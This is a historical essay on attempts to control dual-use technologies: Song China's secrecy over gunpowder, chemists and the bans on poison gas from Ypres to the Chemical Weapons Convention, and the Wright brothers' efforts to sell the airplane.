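The Song dynasty ruled most of China from 960, and only the south from 1127 until 1279. It counts as a second originator because it was the first state known to have made gunpowder weapons in very large numbers, and it tried to keep its lead. It was never quite the only state with such weapons. In 975 the small state of Wuyue sent the Song a unit of soldiers who already knew how to use fire arrows.

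The court was open about gunpowder at first. It rewarded inventors, and after a militiaman named Shi Pu demonstrated fireballs and gunpowder arrows in 1002, it printed instructions for making them and distributed these throughout the realm. The earliest surviving military gunpowder formulas are in the *Wujing Zongyao*, an encyclopaedia of warfare completed in 1044. According to Sinvany (2015), in *The Invention of the First Gun*, the court commissioned it in 1040 during a confrontation with Western Xia, a state on its north-western border. The only surviving copy dates from 1510, so copyists may have altered the text. The formulas contain about 50% saltpetre, too little to explode but enough to burn fiercely.

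Secrecy seems to have come with mass production. During the eleventh century the court concentrated gunpowder production in large workshops in Kaifeng, the capital. The Needham Research Institute's *Typed translation of an 11th century text by Sung Min-Chhiu* contains an account of the city's gunpowder mills and petroleum distilleries by the scholar Song Minqiu, who died in 1079. Those in charge had to memorize the written procedures and were forbidden to show them to outsiders. In 1083 the court sent 100,000 gunpowder arrows to one garrison and 250,000 to another. Keeping a recipe secret is difficult on that scale, because so many people have to make, carry and use the product.

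The court also restricted trade in the ingredients, but modern accounts disagree about when. Some date a ban on private trade in saltpetre and sulphur to 1067. Others cite a 1073 decree that forbade all subjects to trade either one across the border with the Liao, a rival empire to the north, or a 1076 ban that covered both the Liao and Western Xia. These may be three separate measures, or later writers may have dated one of them twice. By the mid-1070s the court had banned this cross-border trade outright, whereas modern states mostly license sensitive exports case by case.

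Sulphur was a poor choice for such a ban, because the Song had very little of it. The Japanese historian Yamauchi (山内) points out in *日本史とアジア史の一接点*, a study of the medieval sulphur trade, that most of the volcanic regions of what is now China lay outside Song territory, in lands ruled by the Liao, Western Xia and other states. The Song's enemies may therefore have had more sulphur than the Song did.

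Song China made up its shortage of sulphur by importing it. Early in 1084 the emperor ordered more than a million arrows, some of them gunpowder arrows, for a general fighting Western Xia. Twenty-three days later he approved a plan to recruit merchants to buy 500,000 *jin* (about 300 tonnes) of sulphur in Japan. Yamauchi thinks the two decisions were connected. Sulphur also came from Korea and Java, and the poet Saadi wrote in a book of 1258 that a Persian merchant had told him of plans to take some to China because it fetched a good price there.

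Saltpetre was a much better chokepoint, meaning an input that many need but few can make. Gunpowder requires more saltpetre than sulphur, and raw saltpetre varies a lot in quality. In a text Needham quotes, a monk from Central Asia tested saltpetre from two districts of northern China in 664. The first batch was useless, and the second burned with the purple flame of real saltpetre. By about the ninth century artisans could produce fairly consistent saltpetre in quantity, but they couldn't explain to scholars exactly how they did it. A ban on exports would have kept the product from foreigners, and because the artisans couldn't explain the method clearly, it was probably hard to steal except by hiring or capturing them.

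### How the knowledge escaped

The Jurchen, from Manchuria, founded the Jin dynasty in 1115, destroyed the Liao and then attacked the Song. When they besieged Kaifeng in 1126, the defenders threw "thunderclap bombs", and a witness wrote that many of the attackers fled screaming. The Jin withdrew after receiving a ransom but returned within months with gunpowder bombs that captured Song craftsmen had made. They took the city in 1127 and captured 20,000 fire arrows.

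The Jin also conquered some of the most productive saltpetre and iron regions in China, as Sinvany shows by mapping resources against the borders of 1080 and 1200. The Song thus lost the craftsmen, a stock of finished weapons and much of the raw material at about the same time. The trade bans had been in force for some fifty or sixty years, but they could not keep the ingredients from an enemy that captured the regions producing them.

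The Jin improved the gunpowder weapons they had taken. In 1221 they attacked a Song city with iron-cased bombs. The Song later made iron bombs too, and by 1259 one of their cities was producing one or two thousand a month. The fire-lance, a tube of gunpowder on a pole that shot flame at close range, passed from the Song to the Jin. A Song governor used it against the Jin in 1132, and the Jin used it to defend Kaifeng against the Mongols in 1232. The Mongols conquered the Jin in 1234, and in 1237 they hurled very large bombs at a Song city.

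Knowledge of gunpowder reached the Middle East and Europe within the next few decades. Needham dates the oldest surviving Arabic mention of saltpetre, in a book of medicines, to about 1240, and notes that Arabic writers called it "Chinese snow". The English friar Roger Bacon described a firecracker in 1267. Hasan al-Rammah's treatise on warfare, which contains gunpowder recipes, dates from no earlier than about 1280, and a Latin book of fire recipes is from roughly the same time.

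| Recipient | Earliest good evidence | Years after the formulas of 1044 | Likely means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | 1127, bombs at Kaifeng | 83 | Captured Song craftsmen |
| Mongols | 1237, bombs against a Song city | 193 | Conquest of the Jin |
| Latin Europe | 1267, Roger Bacon | 223 | Disputed |
| Arabic-speaking Middle East | About 1280, al-Rammah | About 236 | Disputed |
| Korea | 1374–76, own production | 330–332 | Purchase from a merchant |

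Counting from 919 instead would add 125 years to every row. The lag for guns is even less certain, because historians disagree about when the Chinese invented them. Sinvany argues for a date between 1127 and 1234, and Haw (2013), in *The Mongol Empire*, thinks weapons firing solid projectiles quite probably existed by 1200. More conservative historians say about 1280. The first European picture of a cannon dates from 1326, so guns took about 46 to 199 years to reach Europe.

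Historians also dispute the route. Many credit the Mongol conquests, which gave Chinese weapons to an army that fought as far west as Poland and Hungary. Needham thinks individual travellers carried the knowledge. He cannot say which ones, but his candidates include Franciscan friars who visited the Mongol court, Christians from Peking who travelled to Europe, merchants, and perhaps one or two Chinese craftsmen. The Arabic sources fit trade at least as well as conquest, since they mention saltpetre as a medicine about forty years before they describe how to use it in war. Saadi's merchant suggests that traders in one of the ingredients were sailing between Persia and China around the time the knowledge spread.

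The Song controls probably explain little of the delay in the west. The Song had lost northern China about 140 years before Bacon wrote. Distance and the fact that hardly anyone in Europe had heard of saltpetre seem enough to explain most of the delay.

### Korea's long wait

Korea is a better test of the controls because it was close to China. The kingdom of Koryŏ traded with the Song and sent them sulphur as tribute in 1030 and 1071, so it supplied an ingredient for a weapon it could not make. It came under Mongol domination in the thirteenth century, and Koreans served in the Mongol invasions of Japan. In the second invasion, in 1281, the invaders used gunpowder bombs. Korean soldiers must have known what the weapon did, yet their country did not make its own gunpowder for another 93 years.

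Ch'oe Musŏn, the son of an official, was born in 1330. As a boy he saw Mongol and Chinese fireworks at the royal palace. Pirates were then raiding the Korean coast, sometimes marching deep inland, and the government could not stop them. Ch'oe, who had become a military officer, decided that Korea needed gunpowder and travelled to China to learn how to make it.

The Chinese authorities kept gunpowder manufacture secret, as they did with other techniques, including cotton growing. Ch'oe learned the three ingredients, but he didn't know how to extract usable saltpetre or prepare the mixture, and his experiments kept failing. He was thinking of giving up when he heard of Li Yuan, a wealthy Chinese merchant who knew a great deal about gunpowder and was in Korea on business. Ch'oe bribed Li to reveal the method, although it was illegal for Li to do so.

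Korea began producing gunpowder between 1374 and 1376, and in 1377 the government set up a laboratory and factory, where Ch'oe designed cannon and rocket weapons. He was later one of the commanders at the battle of Jinpo, where Korean ships used the new guns to defeat the pirates.

The speed at the end is the best evidence that secrecy had been holding Korea back. Ch'oe had the motive, the names of the ingredients and, once he could demonstrate the weapon, a government willing to pay. He lacked the method, which one well-informed person could teach him. But his search accounts for only part of the delay. If he began at the age of twenty, it lasted at most about 25 of the 330 years since the *Wujing Zongyao*. Earlier Koreans may have tried and failed without leaving a record, or may not have tried because they knew the Chinese would refuse. Few of them may have wanted gunpowder badly enough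 before the pirates came.

Japan's history makes the last explanation more plausible. Japan had plenty of sulphur and had exported it to China since the end of the tenth century. Its merchants knew how well sulphur burned, and in 1309 some of them used it to set fire to the city now called Ningbo after Chinese officials extorted goods from them. Japan had no saltpetre of its own. Yamauchi argues that it should have been able to get some from the mainland, but he knows of no record of anyone importing saltpetre to make gunpowder before the sixteenth century, and he leaves the reason open. Chinese controls may have contributed there too. But if a country with so much sulphur could go without gunpowder for more than 450 years after 1044, apparently without much effort to get it, Chinese secrecy cannot explain all of Korea's 330-year delay.

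### What the controls achieved

The alchemists had no discernible effect on whether armies used gunpowder, which armies used it, when, or on what terms. They did not control the ingredients, and as far as anyone can tell, they never tried to establish a norm.

The Song court wanted to decide who had gunpowder, not to prevent its military use. It may have succeeded with the Liao, since there is little evidence that they had gunpowder weapons before they fell in 1125. Evidence is also scarce for Western Xia, but there it is a weaker sign that the Song succeeded. A metal gunpowder weapon that may date from before that state's fall in 1227 has been found in its former territory, and its officials are known to have translated Chinese military books. Chinese secrecy, under the Song and later dynasties, probably also delayed Korea's adoption of gunpowder by some years or decades. There is no evidence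 in the sources that the Song ever tried to set terms for how a foreign army could use gunpowder, and once the Jin had the craftsmen, they could use it as they liked.

Even a successful delay helped the Song less than it might seem, because they had the most control when gunpowder was least useful. The powder of 1044 was mainly good for starting fires. Western Xia had beaten the Song in 1042 even though the Song had gunpowder, and fought them to a stalemate forty years later. Sinvany reports that Haw dates truly explosive gunpowder to 1161 at the latest, while the historian Tonio Andrade prefers 1221. By either date, the Jin had been making their own gunpowder for decades.

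Nobody knows how well the Song enforced the trade bans. Even for the 1084 sulphur order, no Chinese record shows whether the merchants sailed. Yamauchi infers that they did because the minutes of a Japanese court meeting in 1085 list five Song merchants, where such records usually name one. A government purchase of 300 tonnes left so little evidence that smugglers taking a few sacks of saltpetre across the Liao border would probably have left none.

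## Chemistry: chemists, their industry and the ban on chemical weapons

### From fertiliser to explosives

Saltpetre was still a chokepoint in 1914. By then armies had replaced gunpowder with much stronger explosives, but these required nitric acid, which manufacturers made mostly from a kind of saltpetre found in Chile. Farmers also used it as fertiliser. When the First World War began, a British blockade threatened to cut off Germany's supply.

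Fritz Haber, a German chemist, had already found a way round this problem. In 1909 he developed a method for making ammonia, the basis of artificial nitrogen fertiliser, and sold it to the chemical company BASF, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the war. Nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen at high pressure over a metal catalyst (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃). Carl Bosch of BASF turned the method into an industrial process, now called Haber–Bosch, and the first plant opened in 1913. Getting from ammonia to explosives takes one more stage, in which a plant burns the ammonia over another catalyst and absorbs the resulting gases in water to make nitric acid. In the autumn of 1914 Bosch promised the German government that BASF would make nitric acid this way on a large scale, and by the following spring it had started.

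Historians commonly hold that the German army would otherwise have run out of munitions in 1915, according to *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017). They think the war would then have been short, as German planners had expected, but that Germany would have lost.

Nobody seriously tried to restrict explosives made this way. High explosives caused much of the war's military death toll of about ten million, but every army already relied on them, and a limit on synthetic nitrates would also have limited fertiliser. After the war the Allies considered dismantling BASF's ammonia plants, but the plants survived, and BASF agreed to share the process with France, which wanted its own nitrate supply. Haber, whose maxim was "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland", would not have supported a restriction.

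### The attack at Ypres

Poison gas came from the same science and some of the same people, but states did try to restrict it, and they began before it was a practical weapon.

The German gas programme probably started with Max Bauer, an officer at army headquarters, who in September 1914 suggested using chemicals against men in trenches. The chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers, at first without Haber. Its sneezing powder did not work, and neither did a tear gas that hardly evaporated in the cold of the eastern front. Falkenhayn then decided to use a lethal chemical.

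Haber, who had joined the committee by then, proposed chlorine. It is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches, and German industry already made it. He wanted to fire it in shells, but the army wanted to save ammunition, so he suggested releasing it from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it. He got the army to staff its gas units with scientists, including meteorologists, and went to the front himself, where he was hurt in a test release. On 22 April 1915, after abandoning seven attempts because of unfavourable wind, the gas troops released about 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium.

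Friedrich and James cite reports of about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, but Schummer's *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (2018) puts the deaths in the hundreds. The Germans took a good deal of ground but could not exploit the breakthrough, because headquarters had doubted the weapon would work and had not prepared enough reserves.

### Why the 1899 declaration did not prevent it

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Germany and other governments agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Gas cylinders are not projectiles, and a shell that also contains explosive has more than one object. Haber made both arguments to a parliamentary committee in the early 1920s. The declaration also stopped binding anyone once a state outside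 it joined the war, as the United States did in 1917.

The attack at Ypres is much harder to reconcile with a separate Hague rule, which banned "poison or poisoned weapons" without mentioning projectiles. But *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (Vec, 2017) finds that lawyers writing before 1915 usually took the rule to cover such things as poisoned wells and food, and that hardly any considered gas.

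Better wording might not have helped much. Haber said that the legal question was Falkenhayn's responsibility, not his own, and that Falkenhayn had reviewed it himself. Many senior German officers detested gas at first, more from chivalry than from respect for the law, but two generals in Flanders were willing to try it. Vec found no article about the Ypres attack in Germany's main journal of international law during the war. British commanders and politicians complained, but in his view the only official objection came from the Red Cross in February 1918, nearly three years after the attack.

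The declaration still had some value. When the Allies answered the Red Cross, they described their gas attacks as reprisals, as the Germans had earlier described theirs. Neither side would have needed this excuse if gas had been regarded as an ordinary weapon.

### Three days of secrecy

Haber understood better than the generals how short a lead in chemistry would be. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff that using mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before the enemy caught up. The army used it anyway that July. Harold Hartley, a British chemist, recovered some unexploded shells, and within about three days his side had identified the contents using Beilstein, the standard handbook of organic compounds. The French began producing the gas in July 1918, a year after Germany first used it, so Haber's estimate was almost exactly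 right.

Chlorine had given Germany even less of a lead, since the British attacked with it at Loos in September 1915, five months after Ypres. Germany could not have kept such substances secret for long. Haber told Allied investigators that chemists had synthesised all the important war gases before 1914. Ch'oe Musŏn had to bribe a merchant to learn how to make gunpowder, but by 1917 anyone with access to a good chemical library could look up the basic facts about mustard gas.

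This also limits how much one can blame on Haber. French soldiers had fired tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and the German army was looking for gases before he was involved. Without him, somebody would probably still have tried a lethal gas during the war. But the cylinders, the specialist troops and the research institute, which had about 2,000 staff by the end of the war, owed a great deal to his energy and connections. He probably brought large-scale gas warfare forward by months, perhaps by a year or more.

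### Chemists who objected

Few scientists refused to take part. Schummer counts about 1,000 German scientists who eventually worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry. The physicist Max Born turned down every offer and worked on aircraft radios instead. Albert Einstein had an office in Haber's institute, and no record survives of him criticising the gas work there.

Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, had a doctorate in chemistry. TU Bergakademie Freiberg's *A Woman Says No* reports that she told him gas was a perversion of science and asked him to give it up. She shot herself with his service weapon shortly after the attack at Ypres. Historians disagree about how far his work on gas was the reason.

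Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist working in Zurich, argued publicly during the war that Germany could not win against the industrial strength of the United States. In 1919 he condemned gas warfare in the journal of the Red Cross. He wrote in a memorandum that chemists had a duty "to draw attention to the dangers of modern technology". Haber accused him of harming Germany when it was at its most helpless.

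Staudinger's refusal did not hinder the German army, which had as many chemists as it could use. He could only try to persuade others that gas warfare was unacceptable, and colleagues were defending it. Haber told audiences in the 1920s that gas was humane because it broke soldiers' nerve and could end a war before artillery killed millions more.

The casualty figures gave this argument some support. Friedrich and James cite a count of about 90,000 soldiers killed by gas and 1.3 million injured, so roughly one casualty in fifteen died, a much lower share than for shells and bullets. Schummer gives an estimate of 300,000 deaths but considers all such numbers questionable. But armies used gas as well as explosives, not in place of them, so the lower death rate is not a good argument for gas. Clark I and II, irritants that passed through gas masks, were meant to make soldiers tear off their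 masks just before a deadlier gas arrived.

### The American campaign against the Geneva Protocol

In May 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. According to The Trench (2018), a website about chemical and biological disarmament, the delegates could not reconcile this ban with the widespread industrial uses of several of the gases. Delegates also objected that an export ban would be unfair to countries that could not make such weapons. The conference therefore agreed to ban the use of gas in war instead. This agreement, the Geneva Protocol, did not limit production or stockpiling, so it required nothing of chemical companies.

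American chemists still opposed the ban. In August 1925 more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles, declared it a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925). They said it would replace humane methods with "the old butchery" and interfere with defence research. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was struggling to survive in peacetime. Its chief, Amos Fries, promoted its work on insecticides and dyes as well as on weapons.

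The chemical industry joined the campaign and, more surprisingly, so did veterans' groups. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history of the episode, quotes the American Legion calling gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". The society lobbied every senator. After a short debate in December 1926, the State Department withdrew the protocol without a vote because it could not get the two-thirds it needed.

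It is hard to say how much the chemists contributed to the protocol's failure in the Senate. In 1922 the Senate had approved a treaty with a similar ban by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after its signing. It did not take up the protocol until eighteen months after signing, which gave opponents time to organise, and President Coolidge's administration neglected to get the backing of the Army and Navy. A better-run effort might have overcome the lobby. But the chemists gave senators expert arguments against the protocol, and nobody of equal standing made the case for it.

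The society changed its position in 1970, and the United States ratified the protocol in 1975, half a century after signing it. The delay had limited practical effect because President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, which was about all the protocol required. According to NTI, an American security organisation, so many members had reserved the right to retaliate that the protocol generally amounted to a ban on first use.

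### Two pesticides that became nerve agents

Research on pesticides and war gases overlapped, so pest control could serve as cover for weapons research. In the 1920s Haber helped the German military secretly fund a pest-control laboratory that also tested war gases, which the peace treaty forbade. Pest-control work he was associated with also led to Zyklon B, the cyanide product that the SS later used to murder around a million people, most of them Jews. Haber, who was of Jewish descent, died in 1934, before these murders took place.

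Gerhard Schrader was looking only for insecticides at the German chemical company IG Farben, and hoped to help reduce world hunger, according to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*. On 23 December 1936 he made tabun, a phosphorus compound far deadlier to people than any gas of the First World War. It blocks an enzyme that muscles need to relax, so the victim stops breathing. Jeffrey Lockwood, who has written a history of insects as weapons, explains that a Nazi decree required every invention with military potential to be reported. Tabun went to the Army Weapons Office in Berlin, and the government later built a factory that made about 12,000 tons of it. Schrader went on to discover sarin, a related compound that is even more toxic.

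VX came from a similar discovery, under a milder rule about reporting toxic compounds to the government. In the early 1950s Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at the British company ICI, found a family of phosphorus compounds that killed mites very effectively. ICI sold one of them, amiton, as a pesticide from 1954 but soon withdrew it because it was too dangerous to handle. British firms had an understanding with the government to tell it about unusually toxic compounds. Samples reached Porton Down, the government's chemical defence laboratory, whose chemists developed more poisonous versions. Britain gave up its offensive programme in 1956 but shared its findings with the United States, which chose VX and began producing it in 1961.

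ICI could in principle have kept quiet, but Schrader's employer would have broken the law of a dictatorship by doing so. ICI's silence would probably not have delayed the weapon for long, because Schrader, by then at Bayer, and a Swedish defence chemist found compounds of the same family at around the same time as Ghosh. Neither reporting rule involved asking the discoverer what the military should do with the substance. Once Porton Down had the samples, ICI had no say over which country would make the weapon.

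### Low utility or taboo?

Soldiers on both sides expected gas in the Second World War, but the main combatants in Europe never used it on the battlefield. Japan used gas in China, as Italy had in Ethiopia in 1935–36.

One explanation is that gas was not worth using. By January 1916 every German soldier on the western front had a mask, and the wind in Flanders mostly blew the wrong way for German gas clouds. Gas slowed armies down and made them carry extra equipment, and an enemy could soon retaliate with gas of its own. This explanation fits well with the use of gas against Ethiopian and Chinese troops, who had little protection and could not retaliate.

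British papers from 1944 seem to fit it too. On 6 July Winston Churchill told his military chiefs that he might want to "drench Germany with poison gas" and demanded a study by sensible people instead of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". According to Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), the chiefs replied that they could mount a huge attack but advised against it. They warned that Germany would retaliate against London and perhaps against prisoners of war, and that gas could slow the Allied advance in France. They gave no weight to law or morality. Schmidt suggests, however, that they may have wanted to keep gas out of the war and exaggerated how prepared they were in order to satisfy Churchill. If so, the military reasons they gave may not have been their only ones, as Churchill evidently suspected.

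Fear of retaliation also deterred Germany, partly because of a false belief. The Allies knew almost nothing about nerve agents, so Germany could have used tabun without facing nerve agents in return. By the usual account, Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make tabun as well. His mistake may have done more to keep nerve agents out of the war than any chemist's refusal. But Germany also had to worry about Allied mustard gas, and by 1944 the Allies had far more bombers than Germany to deliver it.

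The political scientist Richard Price offers a different explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He points out that people have denounced many new weapons as cruel, including the crossbow and the submarine, and then accepted them once they proved useful. Gas is the exception, and its physical effects do not explain why, because burning to death is not obviously better than choking. Price thinks the 1899 declaration mattered because it put gas in a category of its own when no army had gas shells to give up. Later treaties built on that category, and the Geneva Protocol described gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". After that, a government that wanted to use gas had to make a special decision and defend it, which it did not have to do for high explosives. Armies that doubted they would get permission had little reason to prepare, so the taboo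 was part of the reason gas was not very useful.

By the end of the First World War, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition and 35% of French, which is hard to explain if gas was simply useless. Low utility also does not easily explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in the Second World War. In 1944 Porton Down's scientists thought mustard gas had great potential against Japanese soldiers on islands, Japan could not strike American cities in return, and the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Supporters of the low-utility view can reply that American planners found they would need far more gas than they had for an invasion of Japan, and that the war ended before they had to decide whether to use it.

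Price's theory also has to explain Ethiopia and China. He argues that the taboo was partly a rule about how "civilised" states treated one another, so it gave less protection to people whom Europeans did not count as civilised. His argument is plausible, but it makes the taboo hard to distinguish from fear of retaliation, since the states that counted as civilised were mostly the ones with chemical industries.

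The modest military value of gas probably explains why governments were willing to give it up, and the taboo probably explains why they gave up gas rather than another weapon of limited value. Neither explanation shows whether a taboo could keep armies from using a weapon they badly wanted. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes from the wider record that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

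### Precursors, inspections and the industry's change of side

In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. One of them was thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in a single step but is also used in inks and dyes. In 1985 Australia invited other governments to coordinate their export rules. The resulting Australia Group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. They agree on common lists of equipment and precursors (chemicals used to make other chemicals), and each member licenses exports under its own law. Licensing avoids the difficulty that defeated the American proposal in 1925, because officials can approve a sale to an ink factory and refuse one to an army.

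The Australia Group's export controls came too late to stop Iraq, which found other suppliers and expanded its own production. Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja in March 1988, nearly three years after the group first met. A Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, had kept selling Iraq thiodiglycol, and a court in the Netherlands later imprisoned him for complicity in war crimes. The controls probably made precursors slower and more expensive to get, but nobody can say by how much.

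The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, goes much further than the protocol. It bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires members to destroy any they have. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and amount suit that use. The Trench traces this principle, the General Purpose Criterion, to League of Nations experts in the years after the protocol. The criterion closes the gap that Haber exploited, because it allows chlorine for treating water but bans releasing it over a trench, whether or not it is fired from a gun.

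A ban based on purpose is hard to check, which helps explain why Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical weapons as difficult to distinguish from civilian chemistry. The convention therefore also lists particular chemicals. Companies that make or use significant amounts must declare them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A member can demand a surprise inspection of another member, although none ever has.

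Such a system depends on cooperation from the industry, which by then was offering it. In 1990 two American manufacturers, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to sell the Army an ingredient for new nerve-gas shells. Officials discussed forcing them to sell, but that June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, so the refusal was never fully tested. Mobay belonged to Bayer, once part of the IG Farben combine that had employed Schrader.

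The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators on inspections that would not expose trade secrets and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. Its reasons were commercial as well as moral, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required.

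### What the ban has achieved

The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. That total covers only what governments admitted to having. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, but continued to use chemical weapons. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been trying to establish what it kept.

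| When | Where | Chemical | Accused | Finding or allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ghouta, Syria | Sarin | Syrian government, not yet a member | UN inspectors confirmed sarin; the US and others blamed the government |
| 2014–2018 | Syria | Chlorine, sarin | Syrian government | International investigators found it responsible for several attacks |
| 2015 | Marea, Syria | Mustard gas | Islamic State | OPCW investigators found it responsible |
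| 2017 | Kuala Lumpur | VX | North Korea, not a member | Malaysia identified VX; the US blamed North Korea |
| 2018 | Salisbury, England | Novichok, a nerve agent | Russia | OPCW confirmed the British identification; Britain blamed Russia |
| 2020 | Russia | Novichok type | Russia | OPCW confirmed the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader; Western governments blamed Russia |
| Since 2022 | Ukraine | Tear gas, chloropicrin | Russia | OPCW found tear gas in samples from the front; the US, Germany and the Netherlands allege chloropicrin |
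| 2024 | Sudan | Reportedly chlorine | Sudanese army | US allegation of 2025 |
| 2024 | Russia | Epibatidine, a frog toxin | Russia | In February 2026 five European governments alleged that it killed Navalny |

The accused governments deny the charges. Most of these cases are assassinations or attacks on people with little protection. Ukraine is the main case of alleged battlefield use against a modern army. Even there, the chemicals allegedly used are irritants and an agent from the First World War, and nobody has produced evidence of nerve agents on the front line.

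The ban is also limited in scope. Schummer objects that it permits research with enough poison to kill, in theory, almost a billion people, and that at least eighty countries reportedly have units doing such research. The ban does not cover napalm, although napalm is just as much a product of chemistry as the banned weapons are.

In terms of the four outcomes, chemists had no effect on *whether* armies used synthetic nitrates, and did not try to. Their record on gas is mixed. Since 1918, no two armies with strong chemical industries have exchanged lethal gas on a large scale, but diplomats wrote the rule against it, and the largest society of American chemists opposed that rule for 45 years. Haber affected *when* gas warfare began, by bringing it forward. Chemists had little control over *who* got the weapons, and even a British discovery made in search of a pesticide ended up in American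 shells.

The industry's influence was greatest on the terms of the ban, especially the rules for inspecting factories, and it gained that influence only after it began to support a ban. In 1926 American chemists feared that a ban would make them lose research money and an Army service that many of them had helped to build. By the 1990s nerve gas was a tiny market, and chemical companies stood to lose more by staying outside the convention than by joining it.

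## How aviation's inventors and diplomats fared

### Looking for a buyer

For a few years the Wright brothers had a kind of control over the airplane that no chemist had over chlorine, because nobody else could build one. In January 1905 they wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights the previous year, in calm air and in wind, in straight lines and in circles (Wright and Wright, 1905). When the War Department rebuffed them, they felt free to deal with Britain. Lieutenant Colonel John Capper of the British army had already visited them in Dayton, Ohio, in the autumn of 1904 and asked for a proposal.

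On 6 June 1905, Octave Chanute wrote to Wilbur Wright that Britain would pay more for the airplane than the United States, and sooner, because its government could draw more easily on secret funds (Chanute, 1905, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). He also thought the airplane would "make more for peace" in British hands, because other countries would soon hear of it in a general way and be less willing to start a quarrel. He warned that the British would probably insist on secrecy and forbid the brothers to take out patents. Wright answered that he and his brother had "no intention of forgetting that we are Americans" and did not expect to make a deal that would harm their country.

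Chanute's deterrence argument required other governments to know that Britain could fly but be unable to do so themselves. Those conditions are hard to meet together, because news that someone has flown strongly encourages others to try. Chanute enclosed a letter from a Captain Ferber at the French army's aeronautical centre, who seemed to him fully aware of what an efficient flying machine would mean in war.

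By December the brothers were considering whether to sell the airplane to a single government as a strict secret. Wilbur Wright told Chanute that he was reluctant to take on "the moral responsibility of choosing the proper one", since he could not know how a government would use it. He also disliked the idea of hiding such an interesting invention until it was out of date. Still, three days later he and Orville signed a $200,000 sales contract with Arnold Fordyce, who represented a group of French investors.

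According to *What Dreams We Have*, the National Park Service's history of the Wright brothers, the brothers insisted that their deal with France include one clause requiring the airplane to go to the French military and another letting them keep negotiating with the US government. The second clause meant they didn't have to choose only one country, but neither clause limited how the French army could use the airplane. France wanted it because of a dispute with Germany over Morocco. By the spring of 1906 the crisis had passed, and the French asked for another year to decide and a guarantee that the airplane could climb to 600 feet. The Wrights refused, and the deal collapsed.

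The Wrights then asked Britain for $100,000 for one machine with instruction, and another $100,000 for the data needed to build more. The British attaché who came to Dayton was impressed but thought the price exorbitant, and his government funded its own research as a substitute, even though the Wrights had not refused to sell.

### How the Wrights lost their lead

On 5 October 1905 the Wrights flew 39 kilometres in 38 minutes. That evening a local newspaper reported that they were making sensational flights every day. Apart from one short flight later that month, they did not fly again until the spring of 1908. Wilbur Wright explained that they had never intended to show the machine before reaching a definite agreement on its purchase. A buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed its trials, but governments had to sign a contract before any of their officials had seen it fly. When a French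 commission came to Dayton in March 1906, the brothers offered it photographs and interviews with witnesses.

Patenting the airplane conflicted with keeping it secret, because a patent holder can sue imitators but has to publish how the invention works. Wilbur Wright reported in December 1905 that the US Patent Office had allowed all the brothers' claims, and the patent followed in May 1906. The patent gave the Wrights a way to make money from their invention, but it was a poor way to keep the airplane from armies. In 1917, with the United States at war, American manufacturers pooled their aircraft patents, including the Wrights', under government pressure.

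Meanwhile others were learning to fly. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 220 metres, and in January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France. Both flights fell far short of what the Wrights had done in 1905, but the two men were flying in public and improving. The US Army finally asked for bids in December 1907 and accepted the Wrights' offer of $25,000 in February 1908. Three weeks later the brothers agreed to sell a French syndicate the rights to make, sell and license their airplanes in France.

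Both contracts required demonstrations. Wilbur flew near Le Mans in August 1908 and Orville flew at Fort Myer, Virginia, in September, which ended the secrecy around their aircraft. Louis Blériot, who had watched Wilbur fly, crossed the English Channel in his own monoplane in July 1909.

The Wrights probably did keep practical airplanes out of military hands for two or three years, a longer lead than Germany had with mustard gas. If they had flown in public from 1905, French aviators would presumably have learned from them sooner. But the brothers were trying to sell the airplane the whole time, and armies went without it because of its price, the lack of a demonstration and officials' scepticism.

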